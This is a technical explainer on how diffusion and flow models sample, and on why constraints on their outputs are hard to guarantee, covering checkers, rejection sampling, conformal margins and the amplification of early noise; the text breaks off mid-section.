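# Why the stochastic sampling of diffusion models makes output constraints hard to guarantee

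## How a diffusion model turns noise into a sample

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new ones resembling them. The examples can be photographs, speech, protein structures or the movements of a robot. A diffusion model differs from other generative models in that it starts from pure random noise, an array of numbers without any pattern, and uses a neural network to remove the noise a little at a time until a picture or a protein structure is left.

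Diffusion models date from 2015, but their early results could not compete with those of rival techniques. In 2020, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel) introduced a version, known as DDPM, that produced images as good as the best of the time. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes diffusion models and the closely related flow models as the main way to generate complex data, including images, video, proteins, molecules and, increasingly, language. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) also lists speech and robotics. Models that write text need a variant of the method that blanks out or swaps whole pieces of text, because a word cannot be slightly noisy.

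### From data to noise

Take a colour photograph 32 pixels on each side. To a computer it is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each of three colours. Ho and colleagues put these numbers on a scale from −1 to 1 and then spoil the picture in 1,000 small steps. Each step shrinks every number slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers that follow the bell curve:

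xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, xₜ is the picture after t steps, ε is fresh noise, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise comes in. In the DDPM experiments it rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Since Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, there is a shortcut from the clean picture to any step:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. With the DDPM settings, the picture enters the mixture at step 500 with a weight of about 0.28 and the noise with a weight of about 0.96. By step 1,000 the picture's weight has fallen below 0.01, and whatever the photograph showed, the result is for practical purposes pure noise.

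This is the forward process, which involves no learning. It provides unlimited training examples for removing noise, each with a known answer.

### What the network learns

In each round of training, the program randomly picks a picture from the collection, a step t and some noise, then mixes the picture with the noise using the shortcut formula. The network receives the mixture and t, and estimates the noise that was added. This estimate is written ε̂(xₜ, t). The program computes the squared error between the estimate and the actual noise, and adjusts the network to reduce it.

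Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy picture, xₜ, so the network cannot recover the exact noise. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible noises. Subtracting this average from xₜ and rescaling gives the average of the possible clean pictures, called the denoised estimate.

The same output also yields a quantity called the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. In plainer words, the score is an arrow attached to every possible noisy picture, and it points in the direction in which such pictures become more common fastest. The conversion is a matter of scale:

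s(xₜ, t) = −ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

A sampler needs only the score to run the noising backwards. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) built their general account of diffusion models on this fact, which goes back to a theorem from 1982, in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. They add that with enough data and a capable enough network, the best solution to the training problem equals the true score almost everywhere. Real networks have limited data, size and training time, so the sampler follows an approximation of the score. The resulting errors come from imperfect learning and would occur even if sampling involved no chance.

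The squared error rewards agreement with the training data but has no term for any rule that outputs should obey. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures that do not match the user's request and generated molecules that bind poorly to their target. If a tenth of the training pictures broke some rule, a perfectly trained model would break it in a tenth of its outputs.

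### One step back

To generate a picture, the sampler (the procedure that runs the trained network) draws x₁₀₀₀ as pure Gaussian noise. This draw is the initial noise. The sampler then works down from step 1,000 to step 1, and the learned sequence of steps is the reverse process. In DDPM each step has this form:

xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − βₜ ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)] / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ z

The part before the plus sign is the predicted mean. It subtracts a small fraction of the estimated noise (about one hundredth around step 500) from the current array, then stretches the result slightly to undo the shrinking of the forward process. The part after the plus sign is the step noise, which is added at every step except the last. Here z is a fresh Gaussian draw, and σₜ sets the size of the noise. Ho and colleagues tried two formulas for σₜ and got similar results from both. With the simpler one, where σₜ² equals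 βₜ, the step noise has a typical size of 0.14 at the beginning of the run and about 0.01 near its end, which is one or two of the 256 brightness levels.

The sampler adds noise while denoising because many slightly cleaner pictures could have led to the current noisy one. These candidates form a small cloud. The predicted mean is the centre of the cloud, and adding the step noise to it gives a random point from the cloud. The cloud is close to Gaussian as long as each forward step is small, which is why DDPM takes so many steps.

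Randomness therefore enters in two places. For the 32-pixel picture, the initial noise is one draw of 3,072 numbers, and the step noise is 999 more draws of the same size, or about three million numbers. Every other operation in the run is deterministic.

### Samplers that use only the initial noise

The step noise is optional. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) shows that the training objective depends only on how noisy a picture is at step t, not on how it got there. Many noising processes therefore share the same objective, so one trained network can serve many reverse processes without retraining. The paper's family of samplers has a parameter, η, that controls the step noise. Setting η = 1 reproduces DDPM, while η = 0 removes the step noise and gives DDIM, a sampler in which the initial noise alone determines the output.

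The relation is clearest when the steps become infinitely small and the reverse process turns into a differential equation. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues give two versions. The reverse stochastic differential equation keeps the step noise:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² s(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw

The probability-flow equation does without it:

dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)] dt

Both equations run backwards in time, from noise to data. The term f describes the shrinking in the forward process, g is the strength of its noise, and dw is an infinitesimal draw of fresh noise. The second equation drops the noise and halves the score term. In the first equation, half of the score term offsets the spreading of samples caused by the noise, so that half is not needed once the noise is removed.

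At every moment of the run, samples moving under the equation with step noise have the same distribution as samples moving under the equation without it. So if the score is exact and the computer solves both equations exactly, the two samplers produce the same share of outputs that break a given rule. Switching off the step noise only makes individual runs more orderly.

In practice the score is approximate and the number of steps is finite, so the samplers differ. Their output is usually compared by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the gap between a set of generated images and a set of real ones; lower is better. On a standard collection of 32-pixel images, with only ten steps, Song, Meng and Ermon measured 13.36 for DDIM and 41.07 for the sampler with η = 1. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, using 1,000 steps and a different noise schedule, found that a stochastic sampler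 did better, at 4.98 against 15.41 for the deterministic one. With a schedule like that of DDPM, the deterministic sampler reached 3.59 and the stochastic one 3.24, so neither type is always better, and the gap between them varies with the setup. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) adds that many practical samplers deliberately give up some accuracy for speed.

Flow matching produces a deterministic sampler more directly. Training pairs a random noise array with a random data example and draws a straight line between them. The network sees a point on the line and learns the velocity that would carry it from noise to data. Many such lines cross at any given point, and the network learns their average velocity, so the paths that samples follow are usually curved. As Lipman and colleagues describe it, the sampler draws the initial noise and then solves an ordinary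 differential equation with the learned velocity. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator from 2024, is a flow-matching model.

"Stochastic" thus describes the sampler more than the model. Mirafzali and Marinescu note that, under mild conditions, every diffusion has a deterministic flow with the same distribution at each moment, and that one can add noise to any deterministic flow without changing those distributions, provided a score term corrects for the noise.

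### What a seed fixes

Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A user who reuses the seed, model, prompt and sampler settings can therefore repeat a run and get the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This holds for stochastic samplers too, because the seed determines both the initial noise and the noise added at each step.

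With DDIM, reusing the initial noise alone is enough to determine the picture. Song, Meng and Ermon found that even runs of 20 steps and 1,000 steps from the same initial noise mostly agreed on the main features and differed in minor details. With DDPM, the same initial noise leads to highly diverse pictures because the step noise differs from run to run.

Fixing the seed makes an output repeatable, but a seed that produces a forbidden picture for a given prompt will then produce it every time. Inspecting the picture from seed 41 also doesn't show for certain what seed 42 will produce, or what seed 41 will produce if one word of the prompt changes.

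### Prompts, compression and the order of appearance

Most picture generators take a written request. A separate network converts the prompt into a list of numbers, and the denoising network receives this list as an extra input at every step, so that its noise estimate depends on the text. On its own this tends to give pictures that follow the prompt only loosely. The common remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training the program sometimes leaves the prompt blank, so that the network learns to work with and without one. During sampling the network runs twice per step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

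guided estimate = ε̂(no prompt) + w × [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

With w = 1, this is just the estimate given the prompt. Larger values push the sample harder towards the prompt. An earlier alternative used CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of GLIDE, an early text-to-picture system, compared the two and found classifier-free guidance more effective. Both methods make the desired outputs more likely but can't guarantee them, because they adjust a sample's path by a chosen amount without checking where it ends.

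Many systems also save computation by working on a compressed version of the picture, an approach called latent diffusion. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array, and the decoder expands such an array back into pixels. All the noising and denoising happens in the small array, and the decoder runs once at the end. According to Liu and colleagues, this works because most of the information in a picture is fine perceptual detail, while its content survives heavy compression. Constraints on what the picture shows apply to the decoder's output, but the sampler directly controls only the small array.

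Whichever variant is used, an image forms from coarse to fine. Ho and colleagues write, "Large scale image features appear first and details appear last." They showed this by stopping a portrait at various points in the run and completing it several times from each point with fresh step noise. Completions from a late point differed only in fine detail, while those from an early point shared little beyond large-scale features. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats this coarse-to-fine refinement as characteristic of the whole method and as a source of fine-grained control. Because of this order, a random draw near the start can affect the composition, while one near the end can hardly affect more than texture.

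### The claim and its two premises

In *Navigating the Alignment Challenges of Diffusion Models*, a preprint from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia posted on 21 January 2025, Jazibiyya, Dina and Ismaeel (2025) state that this randomness stands in the way of guarantees. They contrast diffusion models with deterministic models, whose results they call predictable.

One premise is that stochastic sampling "makes it difficult to guarantee" that outputs will consistently respect constraints or avoid harmful content. The other is that small deviations early in a run "can propagate and amplify" during denoising until they produce an output nobody intended.

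The randomness and amplification premises both sound plausible, but *Navigating the Alignment Challenges of Diffusion Models*, a preprint by Jazibiyya and colleagues, supports neither. It has not been peer reviewed, reports no experiments and derives no results. It cites a 2023 paper on speeding up large language models for the randomness premise and a 2019 paper on the same subject for the amplification premise. The contrast with deterministic models is also shaky, because DDIM and flow matching use no randomness after the initial noise is drawn, and fixing the seed removes that randomness too.

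None of this makes the premises false, but they need separate tests because either could be true without the other. Even if early differences always faded, a model could still put one output in a thousand outside the permitted set (the outputs that satisfy the constraint). Early differences could also always grow while every output they led to stayed in that set.

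## What it takes to guarantee a constraint

Whether random sampling rules out a guarantee depends on how strong the guarantee must be and what kind of constraint it covers. A drone operator who must keep every planned flight path out of a no-fly zone needs a stronger guarantee than an image service that wants few complaints. The constraints also differ in kind, because a program can check a path against the zone's coordinates, but no such check exists for whether an image is offensive.

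### Four strengths of assurance

The table lists four kinds of assurance from strongest to weakest. Here x is one output, C is the set of permitted outputs, and the violation rate is the probability that x falls outside C.

| Assurance | Condition | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample | x lies in C for every possible draw of the noise | No violations at all |
| Probability one | The violation rate is exactly 0 | Violations from noise draws whose total probability is zero |
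| Probability at least 1 − δ | For each prompt, the violation rate is at most a small number δ | Violations in up to a share δ of runs, on any prompt |
| Low average rate | Over a stated mix of prompts, the violation rate is small | Some prompts may fail every time |

A constraint that holds with probability one need not hold for every sample. For example, a random real number between 0 and 1 can equal exactly one half, although the probability of this is zero. A computer rounds real numbers to a finite set of values, each of which can have a small positive probability. A proof that violations have probability zero may therefore not apply once the sampler is implemented on a computer.

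A bound on the violation rate for each prompt is much stronger than a bound on the average rate. Suppose a service receives 10,000 different prompts equally often, and one of them always yields a forbidden picture while the others never do. The average violation rate is 1 in 10,000, but the rate for that one prompt is 100%.

Some methods constrain an average amount, which is weaker still. For a robot's planned motion x, let g(x) be the robot's speed minus its speed limit, in metres per second. If a method only requires g to average at most zero, slow motions can make up for fast ones. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) prevents this by replacing g with its positive part, [g]₊, which is zero for every permitted motion. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if the numbers are zero with probability one, so the condition E([g(x)]₊) ≤ 0, where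 E is the average over samples, requires a violation rate of exactly zero.

Outputs can also be good on average while a few are very bad. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) gives the example of generated molecules that are stable on average, though a non-negligible share are highly unstable. Its method also penalises the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost of the worst outputs, such as the worst 5%. In experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion, this improved the worst outcomes while the average stayed competitive. Liang and Yu also bound how far the sampler can stray from its target distribution, assuming among other things that costs are bounded. However, the target distribution only reweights the original model's outputs by positive factors, so any kind of output that had some probability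 before still has some afterwards. The method therefore lowers the risk of a violation but can't rule one out.

### Three kinds of constraint

The easiest constraints to work with have an exact test, a formula or program h such that h(x) ≥ 0 precisely when x is permitted. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) lists examples from science and engineering, including conservation laws, boundary conditions and zero divergence in an incompressible fluid (as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it). *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that the electric charges on the atoms of a neutral molecule sum to zero. Scientists usually need these as hard constraints, meaning that every sample must meet them. According to *Predict-Project-Renoise*, methods that build a constraint into training enforce it only softly.

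An exact test sometimes applies to something the sampler does not handle directly. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a method that corrects a sample's path using a barrier function, which is non-negative exactly on the permitted set. The method gives deterministic guarantees for physical equations, limits on pixel values and limits on how abruptly a robot may move. With latent diffusion, where the sampler works on a compressed array, the same corrections only made the decoded picture more likely to comply. Checking for collisions is similarly difficult if the diffusion model outputs motor commands, because a program needs a model of the robot's dynamics to work out where those commands lead. The test is then no more exact than the dynamics model.

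When nobody can write a formula for a constraint, developers often train a classifier, a second network that judges finished outputs. One example is OpenAI's moderation model, which takes text or images and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of potentially harmful content, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The score can be turned into a formula by defining h(x) as a threshold minus the score, so that h(x) ≥ 0 means the classifier accepts the picture. A program can then guarantee that every released picture passes the classifier, but not that it is free of, say, graphic violence, because the classifier only estimates that.

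Norms such as "not harmful" or "not demeaning" have no agreed test. Two careful people can disagree about a war photograph, and the same person may accept it in a newspaper but object to it in a children's book. A classifier's error rate is also uncertain for these norms, because someone has to decide the right answers before it can be measured. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* makes the same distinction from an engineering perspective and calls it nontrivial to construct a barrier for semantically inappropriate images. This difficulty would remain even if the model were perfectly trained and involved no randomness.

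### The positive-probability argument

The natural argument for Jazibiyya and colleagues' first premise, that randomness makes guarantees difficult, has four steps:

1. Gaussian noise gives every region of the space a positive probability, however small.
2. The sampler turns noise into outputs, so every region of outputs has a positive probability too.
3. Some region of outputs violates the constraint.
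4. Each run therefore has a positive chance of a violation, and with enough runs a violation will happen sooner or later.

Step 1 is correct for ideal Gaussian noise, and step 3 holds for almost any useful constraint, but step 2 is false for a perfect model. Suppose that each training example is a single number, always either −1 or 1. Adding noise spreads the examples over the whole number line, so every region has a positive probability during the run. But by the end, a perfect reverse process has moved every sample to −1 or 1. Chance determines which of the two comes out, but it can't produce another value, such as 0.3. So with a perfect model, chance alone creates no violations that weren't already in the data.

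Because the last step adds no noise, a perfect network would satisfy some constraints on every draw of the earlier noise, even the most extreme. In both DDPM and DDIM, the formula for the last step reduces to the denoised estimate, which for a perfect network is an average of possible clean pictures. The output would therefore satisfy any constraint that averaging preserves. For example, if every training picture has the same total brightness, so does any average of them.

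Li and colleagues tested a constraint of this kind. They adjusted four collections of images so that the overall brightness of each picture satisfied a fixed linear equation, then trained standard diffusion models on them. Between 99.9% and 100% of the generated pictures broke the equation, both with DDPM sampling and with DDIM, which adds no step noise. The cause is imperfect learning, because a perfect network would have satisfied the equation whatever the initial noise or step noise. These rates include slight misses as well as large ones, since an equation leaves no margin for error. Other generative models can fail in the same way. In a similar test on handwritten digits, variational autoencoders, an older type, broke the equation in roughly 30% to 40% of cases.

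The same experiments show that a sampler can use random numbers and still guarantee a constraint, as long as the draws that matter for the constraint are made inside the permitted set. Li and colleagues changed the last DDPM step so that it draws at random only from pictures that satisfy the equation. For DDIM, they also did this at selected earlier steps. Violations fell to zero on all four collections, and FID, a measure of image quality, improved slightly in every comparison.

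Two papers help explain how a network trained only on valid examples can produce invalid outputs. *Integration Matters* (2026) compares lightly noised training examples with the states in sampling runs at the same noise level. The network tends to recover outputs that satisfy the constraint when it starts from the noised examples, but violations appear along the sampling runs. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) describes the mechanism for tasks with discrete choices. An imperfect score estimate can drive a run into states that would hardly ever arise from adding noise to a valid solution, and the standard update can then preserve the wrong choices already made.

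For a real network, step 2 is often closer to the truth. Deterministic sampling does not help, because the run still begins with a random draw. The probability-flow equation is the version of the reverse process without step noise. If the learned velocity is smooth and has limited steepness, an exact solution of this equation would map the space of initial noises one-to-one onto the whole space of outputs. Every region of outputs, permitted or not, would then have a positive probability under the deterministic sampler as well.

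Many practical samplers depart from this ideal by clipping their final values, so that any pixel above 1 becomes 1 and any pixel below −1 becomes −1. The probability of a pixel value outside that range is then zero for any network and any noise, so clipping guarantees this very simple constraint for every sample.

The argument also doesn't establish how likely a violation is. A standard Gaussian number has a positive probability of exceeding 10, but that probability is only about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week. If each image had that probability of violating the constraint, a service of this size would wait about 600 billion years on average for a violation. Whether an eventual violation matters therefore depends on the violation rate, which is determined by the training data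 and the quality of the network as well as the noise.

### What a small violation rate amounts to

If each sample violates the constraint with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating a constraint, a batch of 10,000 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation. A user who makes ten pictures has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. At the same rate, a service that makes 4 billion pictures a week should expect 400,000 violations in that time. To have a 99% chance of a week without any, the service would need a violation rate below about 1 in 400 billion.

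Testing samples cannot confirm that the violation rate is zero. If a tester draws n independent samples and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. If the violation rate is p, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. A clean test of 1,500 samples therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 500. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean samples, and the result holds only for the model, settings and mix of prompts tested.

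Some zeros in published tables need this treatment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 0.00% of extremist test prompts ended with an unsafe image on the screen. The card doesn't state how many prompts were in this category, but the percentages fit a total of 39 or a multiple of it. For instance, the older model's rate of 2.56% equals one failure in 39. If there were 39 prompts, the zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% on such prompts.

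### Checking the finished sample and drawing again

The simplest way to enforce a constraint without changing the sampler is rejection sampling. A program generates a sample, tests it and releases it if it passes. Otherwise, the program discards the sample and starts again with fresh noise. Rejection sampling is the baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

When a constraint has an exact test, rejection sampling guarantees that every released sample satisfies it by discarding those that fail, so randomness does not make the guarantee difficult in principle. The guarantee holds however badly the model is trained and however much noise each step adds. Rejection sampling also preserves the relative frequencies of the permitted outputs. For example, if the model draws twice as many cats as dogs among its permitted pictures, the released pictures will have the same ratio.

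Rejection takes more computing time when fewer samples pass. If a share p of the samples passes, the program needs 1/p draws on average for each sample it releases, which is 1.1 draws at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.01. It would need at least 1,000 for the brightness equation in Li and colleagues' experiments, where 99.9% or more of the samples failed. Rejection works badly for equations because the permitted set is infinitely thin, so a sampler that isn't designed to target it will practically never land on it.

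Rejection sampling also can't guarantee a sample by a given time. If half of the samples pass, the chance of 20 failures in a row is about one in a million, but if samples rarely pass, the program may run until somebody stops it. An image service can return an error message, but a robot moving towards a wall needs a safe action immediately, so its designers have to provide a fallback, such as braking.

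With a fallible checker, the guarantee is only as good as the checker. Suppose that 10% of a model's samples violate the constraint, and that the checker misses 5% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the permitted samples. Of 1,000 samples, 100 are violations, and 5 of these get through. Of the 900 permitted samples, 18 are blocked and 882 get through. The released set has 887 samples, and 5 of them, or about 0.6%, are violations. In general,

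released violation rate = v·m / [v·m + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

where v is the violation rate before checking, m is the share of violations that the checker misses, and f is the share of permitted samples that it blocks.

The result depends heavily on v, which the developer does not control. If users switch to prompts for which half of the samples are violations, about 5% of the samples that pass the same checker will be violations. If a prompt produces only violations, every released sample is one. A program that redraws until a sample passes would then release a violation after 20 draws on average, if misses are independent. Redrawing, which is harmless with an exact test, can therefore let violations through a fallible checker. Refusing the request after one or two failures is safer, although a determined user can still resubmit it.

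### Output checkers in current services

The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) names prompt filters and safety checkers as the two widely used ways of controlling content without changing the model. Large services combine them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 card describes checks on the request before generation, on any pictures the user uploads, and on the finished image before the user sees it. Runway, which sells video generation, describes a layered system in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. The system compares uploads with databases of known abuse images and uses a classifier for material that is not yet in them.

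OpenAI's published rates may not come from diffusion models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) introduced a ChatGPT image generator that is autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece in sequence, much as a language model writes text. The earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not specify which method those versions use, so their rates are weak evidence about diffusion samplers. The rates are still useful evidence about checkers, which are applied to the finished picture regardless of how it was generated.

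The most detailed counts are in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Testers used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and the results were as follows:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image checker | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by the image or prompt checker | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
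| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In thinking mode, the model reasons about the request first and often turns a harmful request into a harmless one. The checkers missed about three times as large a share of violations as in standard mode, but there were far fewer violations. Undetected violations therefore made up almost the same share of all images in the two modes, at 0.9% and 0.8%.

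These counts also give some idea of how much a second checker adds. In standard mode, the image checker missed 12.7% of the violations and the prompt checker missed 22.8%. If their misses were unrelated, about 20 of the 685 images would have been missed by both, but 27 were. An image missed by one checker was therefore somewhat more likely than average to be missed by the other, so multiplying the miss rates of several checkers would make a system look safer than it is.

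In these figures, a "violation" is a picture that an automated grader judged to break OpenAI's policy, by consensus over ten judgements. If the grader and the checkers miss the same kinds of violation, those pictures don't show up in the table.

OpenAI reports that in an end-to-end evaluation of Images 2.5, released in September 2026, 1.09% of adversarial prompts ended with an unsafe image on the screen for Sunburst, the more precise version, and 1.41% for Flare, the faster one. Images 2.0 had 1.64% in the same evaluation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its own card had reported 0.9% five months earlier, which illustrates how much such figures depend on the test. Outside tests can also give very different results. On the T2ISafety benchmark, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of only 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5, two other image generators.

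The 2.5 figures vary by subject. With Sunburst, 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 2.86% of the prompts about wrongdoing ended in an unsafe image. Safety on the sexual prompts depended mostly on the checkers, which blocked 89.1% of the attempts, while only 10.4% led to a safe picture. OpenAI stresses that the test prompts were adversarial and do not reflect ordinary use, so multiplying any of these rates by 4 billion images a week would be a mistake.

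OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) states that its video generator Sora is a diffusion model, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes Sora 2 as building on Sora. The Sora 2 checkers scan video frames, captions and audio transcripts. Depending on the category, they blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos and let through 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless ones. For violence and gore, they missed 4.9% of the violations and blocked 3.0% of the harmless videos, close to the worked example above. If 10% of videos were violations before checking, as in that example, about 0.6% of the released videos would be violations.

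The Sora 2 card is unusual in reporting both misses and false alarms. For Images 2.0, OpenAI gives miss rates but no false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell how much of a low miss rate comes from blocking too much. Buyers of detection tools often know even less. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that an engineer choosing a detector for child abuse material typically can't find out how the vendor trained it, let alone how often it misses AI-generated images.

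### Guarantees from calibration data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a safety margin. Its guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ and does not depend on the model being accurate.

*From Uncertain to Safe* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the control of physical systems such as fluids and fusion plasmas. The paper's diffusion model generates both a sequence of control signals and a prediction of the system's response. A safety score computed from the response must stay below a bound. The prediction may be wrong, so a sequence that looks safe may be unsafe in reality.

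To allow for this, Hu and colleagues set aside a calibration set of examples whose true response they know. For each example, they compute the difference between the predicted and the true safety score. With 99 examples and a target of 95% coverage, the margin is the 95th smallest error. For a new case, the true score has at least a 95% chance of lying within this margin of the predicted score. The simplest use would be to accept a control sequence only if its predicted score plus the margin stays below the bound. Hu and colleagues go further and use the margin in additional training and to guide the sampler. Across three test problems, theirs was the only method compared that met all the safety constraints.

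The 95% guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping a calibration example with a new case does not change the statistics. Generated control sequences violate this assumption because the model is meant to find better sequences than those in the data. Hu and colleagues therefore weight each calibration error by how much more or less likely the example is under the model's output than in the calibration data. The corrected guarantee depends on accurate weights, and weighting cannot compensate for types of sequence missing from the calibration set.

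When a program uses the margin as a filter, fewer than 95% of the sequences it accepts and runs may be safe. The method ensures only that at most 5% of all generated sequences are both unsafe and accepted. If the filter accepts a fifth of all sequences, up to a quarter of the accepted ones could be unsafe.

This method also needs many examples to guarantee a very small error rate. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 calibration examples to give a finite margin. Each example also needs a true value for comparison. An experiment or simulation can supply that value for a safety score in physics, but for "not harmful" the true value is somebody's judgement, so the guarantee would cover agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set.

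### Approving a list of seeds

A seed fixes every random draw of a run, so a developer can remove chance from a finished product. The developer generates pictures from, say, 100 seeds, inspects them, and lets the product use only the seeds whose pictures were acceptable. As long as the model, prompt, settings and hardware stay the same, every output is one that somebody has already approved. This works even for a norm without an agreed test, because the developer only has to judge a finite number of pictures.

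Each approval covers one combination of seed and prompt. A greeting-card app with 50 motifs and 20 backgrounds has 1,000 prompts, so checking 100 seeds for each means inspecting 100,000 pictures, which is a lot of work but possible. If users can type their own prompts, there are too many combinations to inspect. A robot whose inputs are camera images has the same problem, because it hardly ever receives exactly the same input twice. Any update to the model also voids every approval.

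Where the method does work, the diffusion model adds little, because the developer has already seen every picture the product can make. The approved list of seeds is in effect a compact way to store those pictures. The developer could instead store the image files and serve them directly, which would also avoid rounding differences between machines.

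## When small early differences decide the outcome

Jazibiyya and colleagues' second premise is that small early deviations can grow during denoising. In practice, some deviations come from the network's errors, which can accumulate. But the reverse process could also amplify differences when the network makes no errors. One can test this with a model that has the exact score, by starting two runs from almost the same initial noise and measuring how far apart they end.

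### Two clusters on a line

Suppose that every data example is a single number. Half of the examples come from a cluster around −3 and half from a cluster around +3, and each cluster follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forward process mixes an example x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = e⁻ᵗ x₀ + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) ε

This is the DDPM shortcut formula with continuous time t and e⁻ᵗ as the weight of the data. The sampler starts from noise z and solves the probability-flow equation exactly, adding no further noise.

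On a line, two solutions of such an equation never cross, so the sampler keeps all starts in order. A start at +0.05 has 51.99% of all possible starts below it. It must therefore end at the number that has 51.99% of the data below it, which is about 2.12. In general,

x₀ = F⁻¹(Φ(z))

where Φ(z) is the share of standard Gaussian draws below z, and F(x) is the share of the data below x.

By symmetry, a start at −0.05 ends near −2.12, so the gap of 0.1 between it and the start at 0.05 grows to about 4.2. Starts at 1.0 and 1.1 are also 0.1 apart, but they end near 3.24 and 3.30, so their gap shrinks to about 0.07. The table follows both pairs through the run.

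| Time t | Weight of the data | Gap from starts −0.05 and +0.05 | Gap from starts 1.0 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 2.09 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.25 | 0.07 |

Over the whole run, a tiny gap grows by a factor equal to the density of starts at z divided by the density of the data at x₀. At z = 0 this factor is about 33 million, because the data almost never take values near 0. It drops below 1 when z is more than 0.43 from zero, so small differences grow for a third of all starts and shrink for the rest.

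Suppose that only the left cluster is permitted. The sign of the starting value then determines whether the output complies, and half of all runs violate the constraint. Raising a random starting value by 0.1 turns a permitted output into a violation in about 4% of runs, those that started between −0.1 and 0. In the other 96%, the increase may change the output's exact value but doesn't affect whether it complies.

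Suppose instead that both clusters are permitted and only values between −1 and +1 are forbidden. The amplification around zero is as strong as before, but only about 3 outputs in 100,000 fall in the forbidden range, the same share as in the data. So with an exact score, amplification matters for a constraint only if the constraint forbids some of the kinds of output that amplification separates.

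The boundary between kinds of output does not have to lie at the centre of the noise. If only 1% of the data belonged to the right-hand cluster, only runs starting above about 2.33 would end there. Small differences between starting values would then decide the outcome near 2.33 but not near zero.

### From one valley to two

The quantity −log pₜ, where pₜ is the density of the noisy data at time t, can be pictured as a landscape with valleys where noisy examples are common. The score points downhill. In the two-cluster example, the landscape has one valley early in the run, with its lowest point at 0. As the noise falls, the bottom of the valley flattens, and at t ≈ 1.14 it starts to rise into a ridge with a new valley on each side. With the DDPM noise schedule, this happens near step 470 of 1,000. A run slightly to one side of the ridge goes into the valley on that side.

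Mirafzali and Marinescu calculate that, for two zero-width clusters at −m and +m, the split happens at t = ½ log(1 + m²). If each cluster has standard deviation c, the time becomes ½ log(1 + m² − c²), which is 1.14 for m = 3 and c = 0.5.

A general criterion comes from Stančević and Ambrogioni (2025), in *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion*. Take a point x* where the score is zero, such as the bottom of the single valley, and a direction v that leads towards the two later valleys. When a valley divides symmetrically, the curvature of the log-density along v passes through zero:

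∂²/∂v² log pₜ(x*) = 0

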